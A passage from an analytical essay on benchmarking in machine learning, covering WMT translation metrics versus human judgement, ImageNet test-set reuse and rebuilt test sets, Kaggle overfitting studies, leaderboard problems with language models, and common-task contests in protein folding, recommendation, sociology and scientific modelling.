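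WMT now uses two kinds of error annotation. In MQM, an annotator marks the faulty words and classifies each error by type. A formula then usually deducts one point for a minor error and five for a major one, so a passage with two minor errors and one major error scores −7. Error Span Annotation (ESA) is quicker. The annotator marks errors as minor or major without classifying them by type, then scores the passage from 0 to 100.

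Researchers also used the accumulated judgements to train *learned metrics*. The best known, COMET, uses a pretrained language model to convert the source text, the candidate and the reference into lists of numbers, then predicts the score a person would give. It can give credit to "left the agreement unsigned" because it does not depend on matching words. More recently, researchers have used large language models to grade translations directly.

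### The 2025 contest

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with 36 teams, to which the organisers added 24 systems, mostly large language models. To reduce the chance that a model had trained on the test material, the organisers collected recent texts, including news from February 2025 and a story an amateur published online that April. For news, speech and social media, they kept the passages that a program predicted would be hardest. People judged translations in 16 language pairs.

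The organisers could not judge every entry, so they first ranked the systems automatically and sent about 18 per language pair to the annotators. For most languages this ranking averaged three learned metrics, which did not include BLEU, and the grades of two large language models. In August, before the human results were ready, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that the automatic ranking might favour systems that use metrics to choose among their own candidate translations.

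The warning was justified, because the metrics exaggerated the lead of a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT. It came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human judges preferred Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached the top group in 14 of the 16 pairs. In English–Japanese, Shy-hunyuan-MT fell to between eighth and twelfth in the human ranking. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the metrics probably favoured it because its developers had used a learned metric and a language-model judge as the reward during training. It was still a good system, and in 10 pairs it was the best of those that met the contest's limits on size and openness.

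The metrics failed more obviously on Egyptian Arabic. Shy-hunyuan-MT again ranked first on the metrics, but people gave it 3.2 out of 100. GPT-4.1, which ranked well behind on the metrics, got 77.0. Many systems had written Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, and a metric cannot penalise that error without information about which variety the reader wanted.

### Did learned metrics really beat BLEU?

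Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report on the companion contest for metrics in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*. They compared metrics with people in two ways. For whole systems, they used *soft pairwise accuracy*, which starts with two p-values for the claim that the first system in a pair is better, one from the human scores ($p^h$) and one from the metric's ($p^m$). The agreement on that pair is $1 - |p^h - p^m|$, and soft pairwise accuracy is the average over all pairs. If people are nearly certain that one system is better ($p^h = 0.02$) and the metric barely favours it ($p^m = 0.45$), the metric scores 0.57 on that pair, although it got the order right. For single passages, they checked how often the metric ordered two translations of the same passage as people did.

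The table below shows results for some well-known metrics on the 14 language pairs with references. The middle column leaves out translation systems whose developers might have tuned them to a metric.

| Metric | Whole systems, all entries | Whole systems, untuned entries only | Single passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.849 | 0.840 | 0.489 |
| chrF (matches runs of letters) | 0.789 | 0.786 | 0.554 |
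| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 (learned) | 0.711 | 0.756 | 0.530 |
| COMET22 (learned) | 0.709 | 0.770 | 0.539 |

As a minimum baseline, the organisers included a program that reads only the source text, so it cannot distinguish between translation systems. It scored 0.509 at the system level.

BLEU, which researchers had spent years trying to replace, did better than two of its best-known successors. Much of this was due to the tuned systems. When they were excluded (middle column), COMET22 improved by six points and drew level with BLEU, whose score hardly changed. Almost nobody trains a system to maximise BLEU any more, so it is gamed less. Lavie and colleagues therefore advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training.

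Tuning cannot fully explain the result, because COMET22 caught up with BLEU but did not pass it. Lavie and colleagues mention harder texts, longer passages and a wider range of languages as possible causes, and say the result needs more analysis. Returning to BLEU on this evidence would be rash, because its agreement with human judges was about 0.15 lower in language pairs with a mediocre human reference translation than in those with an excellent one.

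That weakness matters more as machines improve. Human translations reached the top group in only six of the 15 language pairs that had them. *REBEAL* (2026) tests the problem by deliberately damaging the references and ranking nine systems again. Five of the seven kinds of damage changed the order of at most two of the 36 pairs of systems. Swapping the names in the references reversed eight pairs under chrF but only two or three under learned metrics. References in the wrong language disrupted the learned metrics more than chrF.

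Lavie and colleagues also estimated how large a gain in BLEU must be to be meaningful, which matters because defenders of the framework celebrate small improvements. On BLEU's scale of 0 to 100, a difference of 0.87 points gives 80% confidence that the difference in BLEU is statistically significant. A difference of 3.0 points is needed for the same confidence that human judges would find a significant difference. Many researchers treat half a point as progress, but even a gain of one or two points may well be a real gain in BLEU that human judges would not confirm. These thresholds come from comparing different systems, though, and successive versions of one system might need a smaller gap.

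### Changes in 2026

If the automatic filter's metrics wrongly placed a system near the bottom, human judges could not correct the error because they never read its translations. Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that people would evaluate all the systems in the next contest. WMT's 2026 task description allows an exception for obviously bad outliers and introduces a contrastive evaluation, in which annotators judge competing translations against each other.

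The references in WMT's metrics contest also changed. WMT (2026) supplied only machine translations that people had corrected or that a program had selected and checked. The contest no longer used translations written from scratch by professionals, which BLEU was designed to use as its standard.

The findings paper on the 2026 metrics contest, listed in Machine Translate's *WMT26* programme, is subtitled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". If this holds, a laboratory could grade its translations without paying for one of the largest commercial models.

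But language-model judges can become training targets too, as one already had for Shy-hunyuan-MT, and they may be biased towards one kind of translation. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a judge that gave human-corrected machine translation an average rank of 1.3 and translation from scratch an average rank of 13.3. The corrected versions may be better, or the judge may be biased towards their style. The judge's developers say only human judgements can show which explanation is right.

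### What the outside judgement costs

Machine translation therefore supports a qualified form of the second premise. The field made measurable progress although people never agreed on a definition of translation quality, because researchers could use judgements made independently of the metric to detect when it had gone wrong. A metric could be useful even if it later became unreliable, as long as someone kept checking it.

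Human evaluation takes a lot of labour. In 2025, annotators made about 106,000 judgements for the 14 language pairs that used ESA. At the average speeds that Kocmi and colleagues report, that is roughly 2,100 hours, more than a full-time employee works in a year, not counting the two pairs that used MQM or the work of writing references. Collecting the translations from 14 language models cost about $410. Much of the labour came from companies and universities, some of which also had systems in the contest. Cohere's employees, for instance, judged the Italian translations, including those of Cohere's own models, so the scorer was less separate from the competitors than in Donoho's definition.

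Paying for human evaluation does not guarantee agreement, either. When several annotators scored the same passages, the correlation between them ranged from 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, where a translation was often either in the right variety or useless, to 0.17 for Maasai, where the translations were largely unusable. It was only 0.23 for Chinese, although the annotators were experienced and most of the leading systems were good. A researcher who rechecked the Serbian results found nonexistent words that annotators had missed and correct passages that they had marked as wrong. Some annotators had penalised every word of a translation for being in the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, while others had barely deducted anything. Random mistakes like these largely cancel out over about 400 judgements per system, but biases that the annotators share do not.

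Even perfect agreement would not show that the translations were useful. Belz (2009), in *That's Nice … What Can You Do With It?*, argued that language researchers relied too heavily on *intrinsic* evaluation, in which output is compared with references or rated by people. Belz wanted more *extrinsic* evaluation, which measures what happens when somebody uses the system for a purpose. The two methods can give different results. Law and colleagues (2005) gave staff in a neonatal intensive care unit the same patient data as graphs and as written summaries. The staff preferred the graphs but chose better treatments after reading the summaries. DARPA's multiple-choice questions of the early 1990s were a step towards extrinsic evaluation, since they measured what a reader could learn from a translation. WMT's annotators look for errors and give scores, which costs less than studying how people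 use translations in a hospital or a courtroom but gives a buyer less information.

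## Whether gains on ImageNet were gains elsewhere

WMT's organisers collect new texts every year, so translation researchers cannot spend a decade raising their scores on the same sentences. Image recognition researchers did nearly that with ImageNet. ImageNet is therefore a hard test of the third premise, that gains on a benchmark are gains on the wider task it represents.

### The challenge

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs, sorted under nouns from a database of English words. From 2010 to 2017 its organisers ran an annual contest on part of the collection. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the rules. Each photograph had one label from a list of 1,000 categories, more than 100 of which were breeds of dog. Competitors trained their systems on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, then submitted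 predictions for 100,000 others (150,000 in the first year) whose labels the organisers withheld.

A photograph labelled "strawberry" may also show a bowl and a table, and a system that answers "bowl" has not really made a mistake. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses per image. Write $C_i$ for the label of image $i$ and $c_{i1}, \dots, c_{i5}$ for the guesses. The *top-5 error* is

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{j} d(c_{ij}, C_i)$$

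where $d$ is 0 if the guess matches the label and 1 if it does not, so one match out of five is enough. The organisers also tried counting only the first guess (top-1), and charging less for confusing two breeds of dog than for confusing a dog with a ship. All three metrics ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers used top-5 alone.

The winning error in the ImageNet classification contest was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto entered a deep neural network, now known as AlexNet, and got 16.4%, while the runner-up got 26.2%. By 2014 almost every team was using networks of the same family, and the winner's error was 6.7%. It fell to 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which puts the error of a trained person at about 5%. The organisers then retired the contest. They had changed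 some of the categories before 2012, so the earliest figures are not strictly comparable with the later ones.

A referee scored the entries in this contest, but in everyday research on ImageNet, researchers mostly scored their own models. The organisers had also released 50,000 labelled "validation" images for trying out systems, and in most papers researchers both developed and tested their models on those images.

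### Why statisticians expected the test to wear out

The danger of reusing a test set was well known. In *Datasets*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness, Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan quote a 1973 warning against "training on the testing data", which happens when a researcher repeatedly refines a classifier in response to its test results. They add that popular test sets are often used for tens of thousands of evaluations.

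Suppose researchers score $k$ models on $n$ test images. If they fixed all the models before seeing any scores, the largest gap between a model's score and its true accuracy grows roughly like $\sqrt{\log k / n}$. If they choose each model in the light of earlier scores, the gap can grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$. With 50,000 images and 1,000 models, and ignoring constants,

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 1{,}000}{50{,}000}} \approx 0.012 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{\frac{1{,}000}{50{,}000}} \approx 0.141$$

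or about 1 point against 14. The winning error fell by only 13 points between 2012 and 2015, so in the worst case reuse could account for a gain of that size.

A gap like this is easy to produce. Suppose somebody fills in 1,000 answer sheets for a test of 50,000 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. About half the sheets will score slightly above 50% by luck. If every answer on the other sheets is then reversed, each sheet will be right slightly more than half the time. These small advantages add up when all 1,000 sheets vote on each question, so the majority vote gets about 54.5% of the test right. On new questions it would still get 50%. A researcher who keeps combining whichever models happened to do well on the test is doing a milder version of the same thing.

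Gains that come from reusing a test in this way, and that disappear on fresh data, are called *adaptive overfitting*. The theory shows only that it can happen, so researchers needed fresh data to find out how much had occurred.

### Rebuilding the test set

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set by repeating the steps used to build the original. They went back to Flickr, collected pictures uploaded in about the same period as the first set, and hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to check them under the original instructions. They then tested a wide range of published models on the resulting 10,000 photographs, which the models could not have been tuned to.

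Accuracy on the first guess fell by roughly 11 to 14 points. The model that scored best on the old test fell from 82.9% there to 72.2% on the new one, and AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. On the top-5 metric, which allows five guesses, the best model lost 6 points, equivalent to about five years of progress in the field.

That looks like the damage the theory predicted, but the pattern is wrong. Newer models came out of more rounds of tuning on the old images, so adaptive overfitting should have made them fall furthest. They actually fell slightly less. The line that best fits the results is

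$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2$$

with both accuracies in percent, so each point gained on the old test was worth about 1.1 points on the new one. Chance cannot explain the drop either, because the sampling error on 10,000 images is at most about one point.

Recht and colleagues think the new photographs were a little harder. They had shown each candidate photograph to at least ten workers and recorded what share agreed that it belonged to its category. From the same pool, they built three test sets that differed in this share.

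| How they chose the photographs | Average share of workers who agreed | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the agreement on the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Agreement of at least 0.7 on every image | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest agreement in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The researchers checked all three sets by hand and removed wrong labels. Even so, average accuracy varied by 14 points depending on the choice of photographs, about as much as it varied across nearly all the convolutional networks (the AlexNet family) they tested. An ImageNet accuracy of, say, 76% therefore depends heavily on how strictly someone filtered the photographs.

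The order of the models hardly changed, except among near-ties. The model that came first on the old test, with 82.9%, came third on the new one, and the model that came fourth, with 82.5%, came first. Both scores on the new test rounded to 72.2%.

The results would look much the same if reuse had inflated every model's score by about the same amount. Ruling that out requires new items drawn from exactly the same source as the old ones.

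### Contests with a second hidden test

Kaggle, a company that hosts prediction contests, divides each test set into a public part and a private part, normally at random. Competitors can submit many times and see their scores on the public part. Their scores on the private part decide the winner and stay hidden until the contest is over. A model tuned too closely to the public part should do worse on the private part.

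Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private test scores in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average differences centred on zero and were mostly within two percentage points. Five contests had larger gaps, and all five had faults that could explain them. One had not split its data at random, three had a public or private test set of about 200 items or fewer, and the last had around 4,000 items that came from only seven people.

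The largest contest received 35,247 submissions on a public test set of about 249,000 items. Its public and private scores were nearly the same, even among the best tenth of the entries, although the worst-case formula allows a gap of 38 points. In two of the other large contests, the best entries' public and private scores differed by about one point, and the public score was higher in only one of them. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for a test set that many people will reuse.

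### Why there was so little overfitting

The worst case requires somebody to use each score as a clue to the test answers, and researchers use their scores less fully than that. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point to what they call the leaderboard principle, that researchers publish a model when it clearly beats the record and mostly forget the rest. Avrim Blum and Hardt had turned this habit into an algorithm, the Ladder, which reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin and otherwise repeats the old record. The error in the record then grows at most like $(\log k)^{2/3}/n^{1/3}$. For 1,000 models and 50,000 images this is about 10 points, again ignoring constants, which is not much better than the 14 in the worst case. But for 100,000 models it is still only 14 points, while the worst-case figure, $\sqrt{k/n}$, is over 100. Researchers follow the rule loosely at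 best, since they see every score they compute on the validation images.

Another explanation is that the models were similar. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, took 66 ImageNet models and checked how often each pair was both right or both wrong about the same image. If the models had made their mistakes independently, this would have happened on 62% of images, but it happened on 85%. All 66 models were right about 27.8% of the images and all were wrong about 4.7%. Testing a thousand near-copies is much less likely to produce a high score by luck than testing a thousand unrelated models.

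The number of categories also helps. A wrong guess on a yes-or-no question reveals the answer, but a wrong guess among 1,000 categories reveals very little. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that with $m$ equally likely categories the worst-case gap is at most about

$$\max\left\{\sqrt{\frac{k}{nm}},\ \frac{k}{n}\right\}$$

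leaving out constants and logarithms. With 1,000 models, 50,000 images and 1,000 categories, that is 2 points instead of 14. A real attacker could do better by starting from a good model, whose two favourite guesses for each image reduce the problem to something like a yes-or-no question. Feldman and colleagues tried this on ImageNet. Their best attack, a deliberate attempt to cheat with 5,000 evaluations, inflated the score by about 3 points. The older formula allows 32.

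Mania and colleagues expect that several of these explanations apply together. The number of categories can't be the whole explanation, because 40 of the Kaggle contests used a metric normally used for yes-or-no predictions, and they looked much like the rest.

### From ImageNet to other pictures

Because there was little adaptive overfitting, the gains were real for photographs like ImageNet's, but the premise requires gains elsewhere too. Kornblith and colleagues (2019) took 16 models trained on ImageNet and measured their performance on other collections of images after further training on each, which is close to how engineers commonly use ImageNet models. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe the models' ranking as almost perfectly preserved. These other collections were also established benchmarks, so the study could not check for adaptive overfitting, but it showed that the advantage carried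 over to different categories.

Olawale Salaudeen and Hardt went further by building ImageNot, a dataset with the same size and number of categories as ImageNet but otherwise as different as possible. Its images came from a crawl of the web, according to *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems page about the work of Hardt's group. A program chose them only by how well their captions matched each category, whereas people had checked ImageNet's images. Salaudeen and Hardt trained six well-known model designs from the ImageNet years from scratch on the new data. They ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved on its predecessors by a similar proportion to its improvement there.

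Six designs can finish in 720 different orders, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the matching order. But landmark designs tend to be further apart than neighbours on a leaderboard, which makes them easier to rank. They also became landmarks by doing well on ImageNet, so the experiment cannot show whether designs that researchers dropped after a poor ImageNet result would have done well on ImageNot.

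### Rankings and scores

Hardt concludes from results like these that rankings, not scores, are "the primary scientific export" of benchmarks. On this view, a leaderboard helps an engineer choose a model but does not show how often that model will be right on the engineer's own pictures. Hardt's October 2026 book on the subject addresses the larger question of why benchmarking has worked at all.

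Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how rankings could survive when scores do not, as an illustration more than an explanation. Give each image a difficulty $\tau$ and each system a skill $s$, and let the probability of a right answer be $\Phi(s - \tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the system's accuracy is

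$$\alpha = \Phi\left(\frac{s - \mu}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2}}\right)$$

Two systems score 83% and 76% on a hypothetical test whose item difficulty has mean $\mu = 0$ and standard deviation $\sigma = 1$. If the mean difficulty rises by half a unit, they score 73% and 64%. Both lose at least ten points and their order stays the same, but the gap between them grows from 7 points to 9. Much the same happened on the rebuilt ImageNet.

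The ranking stays the same across tests here because a single number describes each system's skill. If one system were better with animals and another with tools, a test with more tools could reverse their ranking. A benchmark can also be so easy that it fails to distinguish between the methods that matter. In the 1990s, support vector machines, another family of methods, competed well with neural networks at reading handwritten digits, which was one reason interest in neural networks dwindled. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that researchers were slow to recognise how much better neural networks did on newer benchmarks such as ImageNet.

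Rankings are sometimes less reliable than scores. On Kaggle, the public and private test items came from the same source, so scores usually carried over to within a point or two. Ranks could still change a good deal, because hundreds of entrants may have almost the same score and chance can reorder them. When systems' scores are far enough apart, their ranking carries over even to less similar data, where the scores themselves may not.

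So the third premise holds for ImageNet in a limited form. A method that was clearly better on ImageNet was usually better at classifying other photographs too. But nobody could infer from its ImageNet score how accurate it would be on those photographs, and fairly small changes to an image could make accuracy fall sharply.

### Wrong labels and several right ones

A test score also depends on the labels being correct. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the contest's test images by hand and found five wrong labels, or 0.3%. That rate is low, but the check was small and done by the organisers themselves. Some images also have more than one plausible label. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate by Shankar and colleagues (2020) that this is true of about 20% of ImageNet's images.

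Purely random errors in the labels would do little harm to a ranking. Take a yes-or-no task in which a share $e$ of the labels is wrong, with no connection to the systems' own mistakes. A system whose true accuracy is $a$ then has a measured accuracy of

$$(1 - e)\,a + e\,(1 - a) = e + (1 - 2e)\,a$$

With 10% of the labels wrong, systems whose true accuracies are 90% and 92% score 82.0% and 83.6%. Both scores are far too low and the gap is smaller, but the better system still ranks higher. Hardt's group proved a stronger result about unreliable annotators: to rank systems, it is best to collect one label per item, because labelling more items helps more than relabelling the same ones.

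Labels with a consistent slant are more of a problem, because a system can learn the slant. Suppose a picture shows a desk with a laptop on it, and annotators tend to choose "laptop". A system that has learned this tendency scores higher than one that answers "desk", although it is no better at recognising objects. Top-5 scoring reduces the problem by letting a system give both answers, but it ignores the other three guesses, however absurd they are. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, when Beyer and colleagues (2020) rescored models against expert labels that allowed several answers per image, the differences between the models became smaller. Some of the later gains on ImageNet may therefore have come from models getting better at guessing which of several correct labels the annotators had picked.

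### What changed with language models

ImageNet's competitors shared a training set, and when the organisers began to allow outside data in 2014, they put those entries in a separate track. A better score therefore usually meant a better method. Language models have no common training set, and outsiders rarely know what each one trained on. A weaker model can therefore rank higher because its training included more material like the test, even if it never included the test questions. Hardt's remedy is to give every model the same extra training on the task before testing it, so that all are equally prepared. Companies do not always give the access this requires, and the results show what a model can do after extra training, which may differ from what its users get.

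Language models can also attempt almost any task, so evaluators combine many tests into one ranking. Hardt compares this to an election in which each test is a voter, a system with well-known paradoxes. If model A beats model B on three of five tests and loses on the other two, A leads with an average rank of 1.4 to B's 1.6. If a weak model, C, is then added and comes last on the three tests A won but second on the two B won, A's average rank becomes 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6. B now leads, although neither model has changed and C is the worst of the three. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can reorder the leaders in this way, and that the more varied the tests are, the more sensitive the ranking is to such irrelevant changes.

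Selective reporting, which a referee is supposed to prevent, has also returned. The website Chatbot Arena publicly ranks models by asking people to vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site's operators, who act as the referee, let a few companies privately test several unreleased versions of a model and publish only the results they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by independent chance errors, the best score would on average be two standard errors too high.

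Benchmarks also wear out faster now. ImageNet supported steady improvement for nearly a decade. In March 2026, when the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of environments that people can solve, leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup. Changing the setup therefore moved the same model's score by almost 30 points, while a small change in the photographs could move a model's ImageNet accuracy by 14.

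One response to short-lived benchmarks is to keep adding items that the current best models get wrong. Hardt's group proved that progress on such a "dynamic" benchmark can stall after a few rounds. Another response is to let language models do the grading, but they favour their own answers, and correcting for this takes some human labels. Hardt reports that when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best possible correction leaves evaluators needing at least half as many human labels as they would without a machine judge.

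## Whether shared benchmarks caused the progress, and what they cost

The gains on ImageNet mostly reflected real improvement in classifying photographs. The fourth premise is that the common task framework helped cause such progress and that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Donoho's main evidence is that the fields where machine learning has succeeded are essentially those that applied the framework systematically.

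This evidence concerns the share of successful fields that used the framework. Anyone deciding whether to adopt it would rather know the share of adopting fields that succeeded, which could be much lower. Suppose 50 fields set up a common task and ten of them make great progress. Every successful field would then have used a common task, even though four out of five adopters made little progress.

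The successes are also easier to remember. *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues, 2025) calls the Netflix Prize "perhaps the earliest and most famous" example, although DARPA's first speech test was 19 years before Netflix announced its prize. Fewer people remember the Message Understanding Conferences, a series of DARPA contests in which programs picked facts out of texts and entered them in a form.

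*Automatic language and information processing* (Sparck Jones, 2001) reviewed these contests along with five other language tasks. The contests had encouraged some useful tools, such as programs that recognise names, but complete systems had made poor progress and still scored only about 50%. In text retrieval, performance had levelled off after nearly a decade of contests, and only 30–40% of the documents that systems returned were relevant. Both programmes tested systems in much the same way as the speech programme did, so a common task is evidently not enough by itself to ensure progress.

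### Computing power, data and demand

Other things changed while the successful fields ran their tests. Sparck Jones accepted that the tests had done much to improve speech recognition, but added that people credited the improvement to them "along with more machine power".

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) tell this history using 45 interviews, archives and a count of published papers. In their account, a statistical system from BBN narrowly beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon in 1987, then won decisively the next year against a larger field. If the 1987 contest was that spring's test, the narrow win means little, because Pallett's notes show that the two laboratories used different sentences. The second win was more convincing. But BBN's method, the hidden Markov model, dated from the 1960s. Linguists had dismissed it as "dumb engineering",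 largely because nobody yet had the computers or the digital data to train it properly. The test results persuaded people that the method worked, but they could not have done so 15 years earlier.

AlexNet's win in 2012 is a similar case. Koch and Peterson describe the network as nearly identical in design to one from 1989, but enlarged from about 10,000 adjustable parameters to 60 million. Its creators could train it because they used graphics processors, which manufacturers had developed for video games and film effects. Cheap computing power is therefore a rival explanation. Commercial demand is another, because Google and Facebook had huge stores of data and a business reason to invest in whatever worked. The network's creators also needed ImageNet's labelled photographs, but these hardly count as a rival explanation, because a public training set is part of the framework.

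Nobody can rerun those 25 years without the tests, so the next best evidence comes from contests that followed roughly the same rules but ended differently.

### Proteins, films and families

Since 1994, structural biologists have held a biennial contest called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Protein Structure Prediction. Entrants receive the sequence of a protein's building blocks and predict its three-dimensional shape. The organisers choose proteins whose shapes laboratories have just worked out but not yet published, so entrants cannot train on the answers. Google DeepMind entered its AlphaFold system in 2018, and a redesigned version largely solved the task in 2020. Two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, the first Nobel that Freiesleben and Zezulka credit to benchmark-driven research.

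Protein structure suited a common task unusually well. Each protein in the CASP contest had a measured shape as ground truth, and biologists had spent decades filling a public archive with solved structures that anyone could train on. Koch and Peterson quote the structural biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, who said the problem had "clear objectives and metrics" and that science is almost never like this. Even so, the contest ran for 24 years before DeepMind entered. CASP kept the problem in a form that newcomers could take up and made their success very hard to dispute, but the breakthrough also needed deep learning and a rich company. The breakthrough was also limited to prediction, and Koch and Peterson point out that biologists are no closer to understanding how a protein folds, which CASP never scored.

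The Netflix Prize had a clear metric too, the root-mean-square error of predicted ratings:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{r}_i - r_i)^2}$$

where $r_i$ is the number of stars a customer gave a film and $\hat{r}_i$ the number the system predicted. Netflix's own system had an error of 0.9525 stars, and the prize was for reducing this by 10%. It took competitors nearly three years. Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico, engineers at the company, explained in a 2012 blog post, *Netflix Recommendations: Beyond the 5 stars*, why the winning method never went into service: the extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering effort. By then Netflix was also streaming films, and could learn from what customers actually watched.

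Netflix still benefited from the contest. It adopted two algorithms from an entry that had won an interim prize in 2007. Together they reduced the error to about 0.88, achieving roughly three-quarters of the improvement that the main prize required. Later entries made real gains on the test, but these were not worth the resources they took. The metric could not show when further gains stopped being worthwhile, because it did not account for the resources needed to run a method.

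The Fragile Families Challenge of 2017 tested whether the framework could help sociology. A survey had followed more than 4,200 American families, many of them poor, for 15 years. Entrants used the earlier interviews to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as school grades and whether the household had suffered material hardship. The organisers held back the answers, which came from a round of interviews that was not yet public. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the results of the 160 entries on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the training average for everyone:

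$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y}_{\text{train}})^2}$$

The best scores were 0.23 for hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for whether a parent had been laid off. Because the formula squares the errors, a score of 0.19 means that the typical error in predicting grades was only 10% smaller than that of the crude guess ($\sqrt{0.81} = 0.9$). Simple models with a few variables often did about as well as complicated ones. The ranking was also unreliable. When researchers resampled the test data, the top entry for grades changed more than half the time.

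When 160 entries using many different methods all fail, the problem is more likely to be in the data than in any one team's work. This is a useful result that sociologists could hardly have obtained without a common task. It does not prove that lives are unpredictable. The data covered only 4,242 families, which is very few for 12,942 variables. Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families and found that the survey had missed things that mattered. One teenager, for example, had better grades than predicted because of a strong network of people outside the immediate family. A different study, of people in their 40s, reached 0.53 for hourly wages.

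A common task speeds up the search for a better method, so it helps most when the main obstacle is the lack of one. The protein archive contained enough information for a better method to succeed. The family survey apparently did not, and competition could not supply the missing information. Netflix got better methods than it needed. The fourth premise is therefore plausible as a claim that shared tests contributed to progress. Donoho makes the stronger claim that the progress could not have come within decades without shared data, shared code and challenges. That may be true, but none of these cases can establish it.

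### Attempts to bring the framework to scientific modelling

Kutz and colleagues want a common task framework for systems that change over time, such as oceans, fluids and robots. They object that researchers score themselves on the existing benchmarks in this area. To show how this can mislead, they trained the same small neural network 1,000 times from different random starting points and asked it to extend a curve beyond the range of its training data. All the runs fitted the training data about equally well, but their error over the full range varied from about 29 to 185 and averaged 67. A researcher who published only the best run would report less than half the average error.

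*Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms* (Wyder, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) presents a first version of its framework, built around two standard chaotic systems. Each method receives twelve scores from −100 to 100, for forecasting, removing noise, coping with little data and adapting to new conditions. No method did well on everything. The best average was 64.5 on the Lorenz equations, a simple model of convection, and 18.9 on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes a pattern changing in both space and time. On the second system, seven of the twelve methods did worse than a forecast of zero everywhere.

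Earthquake waves were harder still. In *The Seismic Wavefield Common Task Framework*, Yermakov, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested 18 well-known methods on simulated waves travelling around the globe, and only two clearly beat a forecast of zeros. They conclude that machine learning is "far behind any meaningful use" on difficult seismic data. This conclusion may be too harsh, since they deliberately kept the training data small and plan to provide much more. They proposed opening the contest to the public in September 2026. *CTF4Nuclear* (2026) extends the framework to fission and fusion reactors.

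The first real competition was on the Lorenz system, at a 2026 workshop. Li (2026), in *Divide-and-Conquer Modeling for the CTF-4-Science Lorenz Benchmark*, describes an entry that went from 56.55 with neural networks to 79.63. Lu (2026), in *Metric-Aware Hybrid Forecasting for the CTF4Science Lorenz Challenge*, started at 61.00 and reached 83.86, well above the 64.5 of the best single method in the original tests. This looks like rapid progress, but both entrants knew which equations had produced the hidden data:

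$$\dot{x} = \sigma(y - x), \qquad \dot{y} = x(\rho - z) - y, \qquad \dot{z} = xy - \beta z$$

They could therefore estimate the three constants $\sigma$, $\rho$ and $\beta$ from the training data and run the equations forward. This was a sensible way to compete, but it doesn't help a scientist who doesn't know the equations of the system being studied. Lu's work on noise may be more widely useful. A smoothing filter published in 1964 removed noise better than Lu's transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models), and switching to the filter raised the overall score from 78.83 to 80.99.

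So far, these frameworks have exposed weak methods, which is valuable in a literature full of self-reported successes. They have not yet led to better forecasts of anything outside the contests, which is unsurprising after about a year, given that speech recognition took decades.

### A faster and narrower field

Koch and Peterson are mainly concerned with how benchmarking affected the rest of research. Most sciences judge work slowly, through peer review, argument and citation, and weigh accuracy, simplicity, cost and explanatory power together. Early AI researchers tried to work this way and split into rival schools that could not agree on what counted as progress. Benchmarking resolved the disagreement by making predictive accuracy the most important criterion. Newcomers could see immediately what a contribution was worth, and the field no longer had to wait for a theory.

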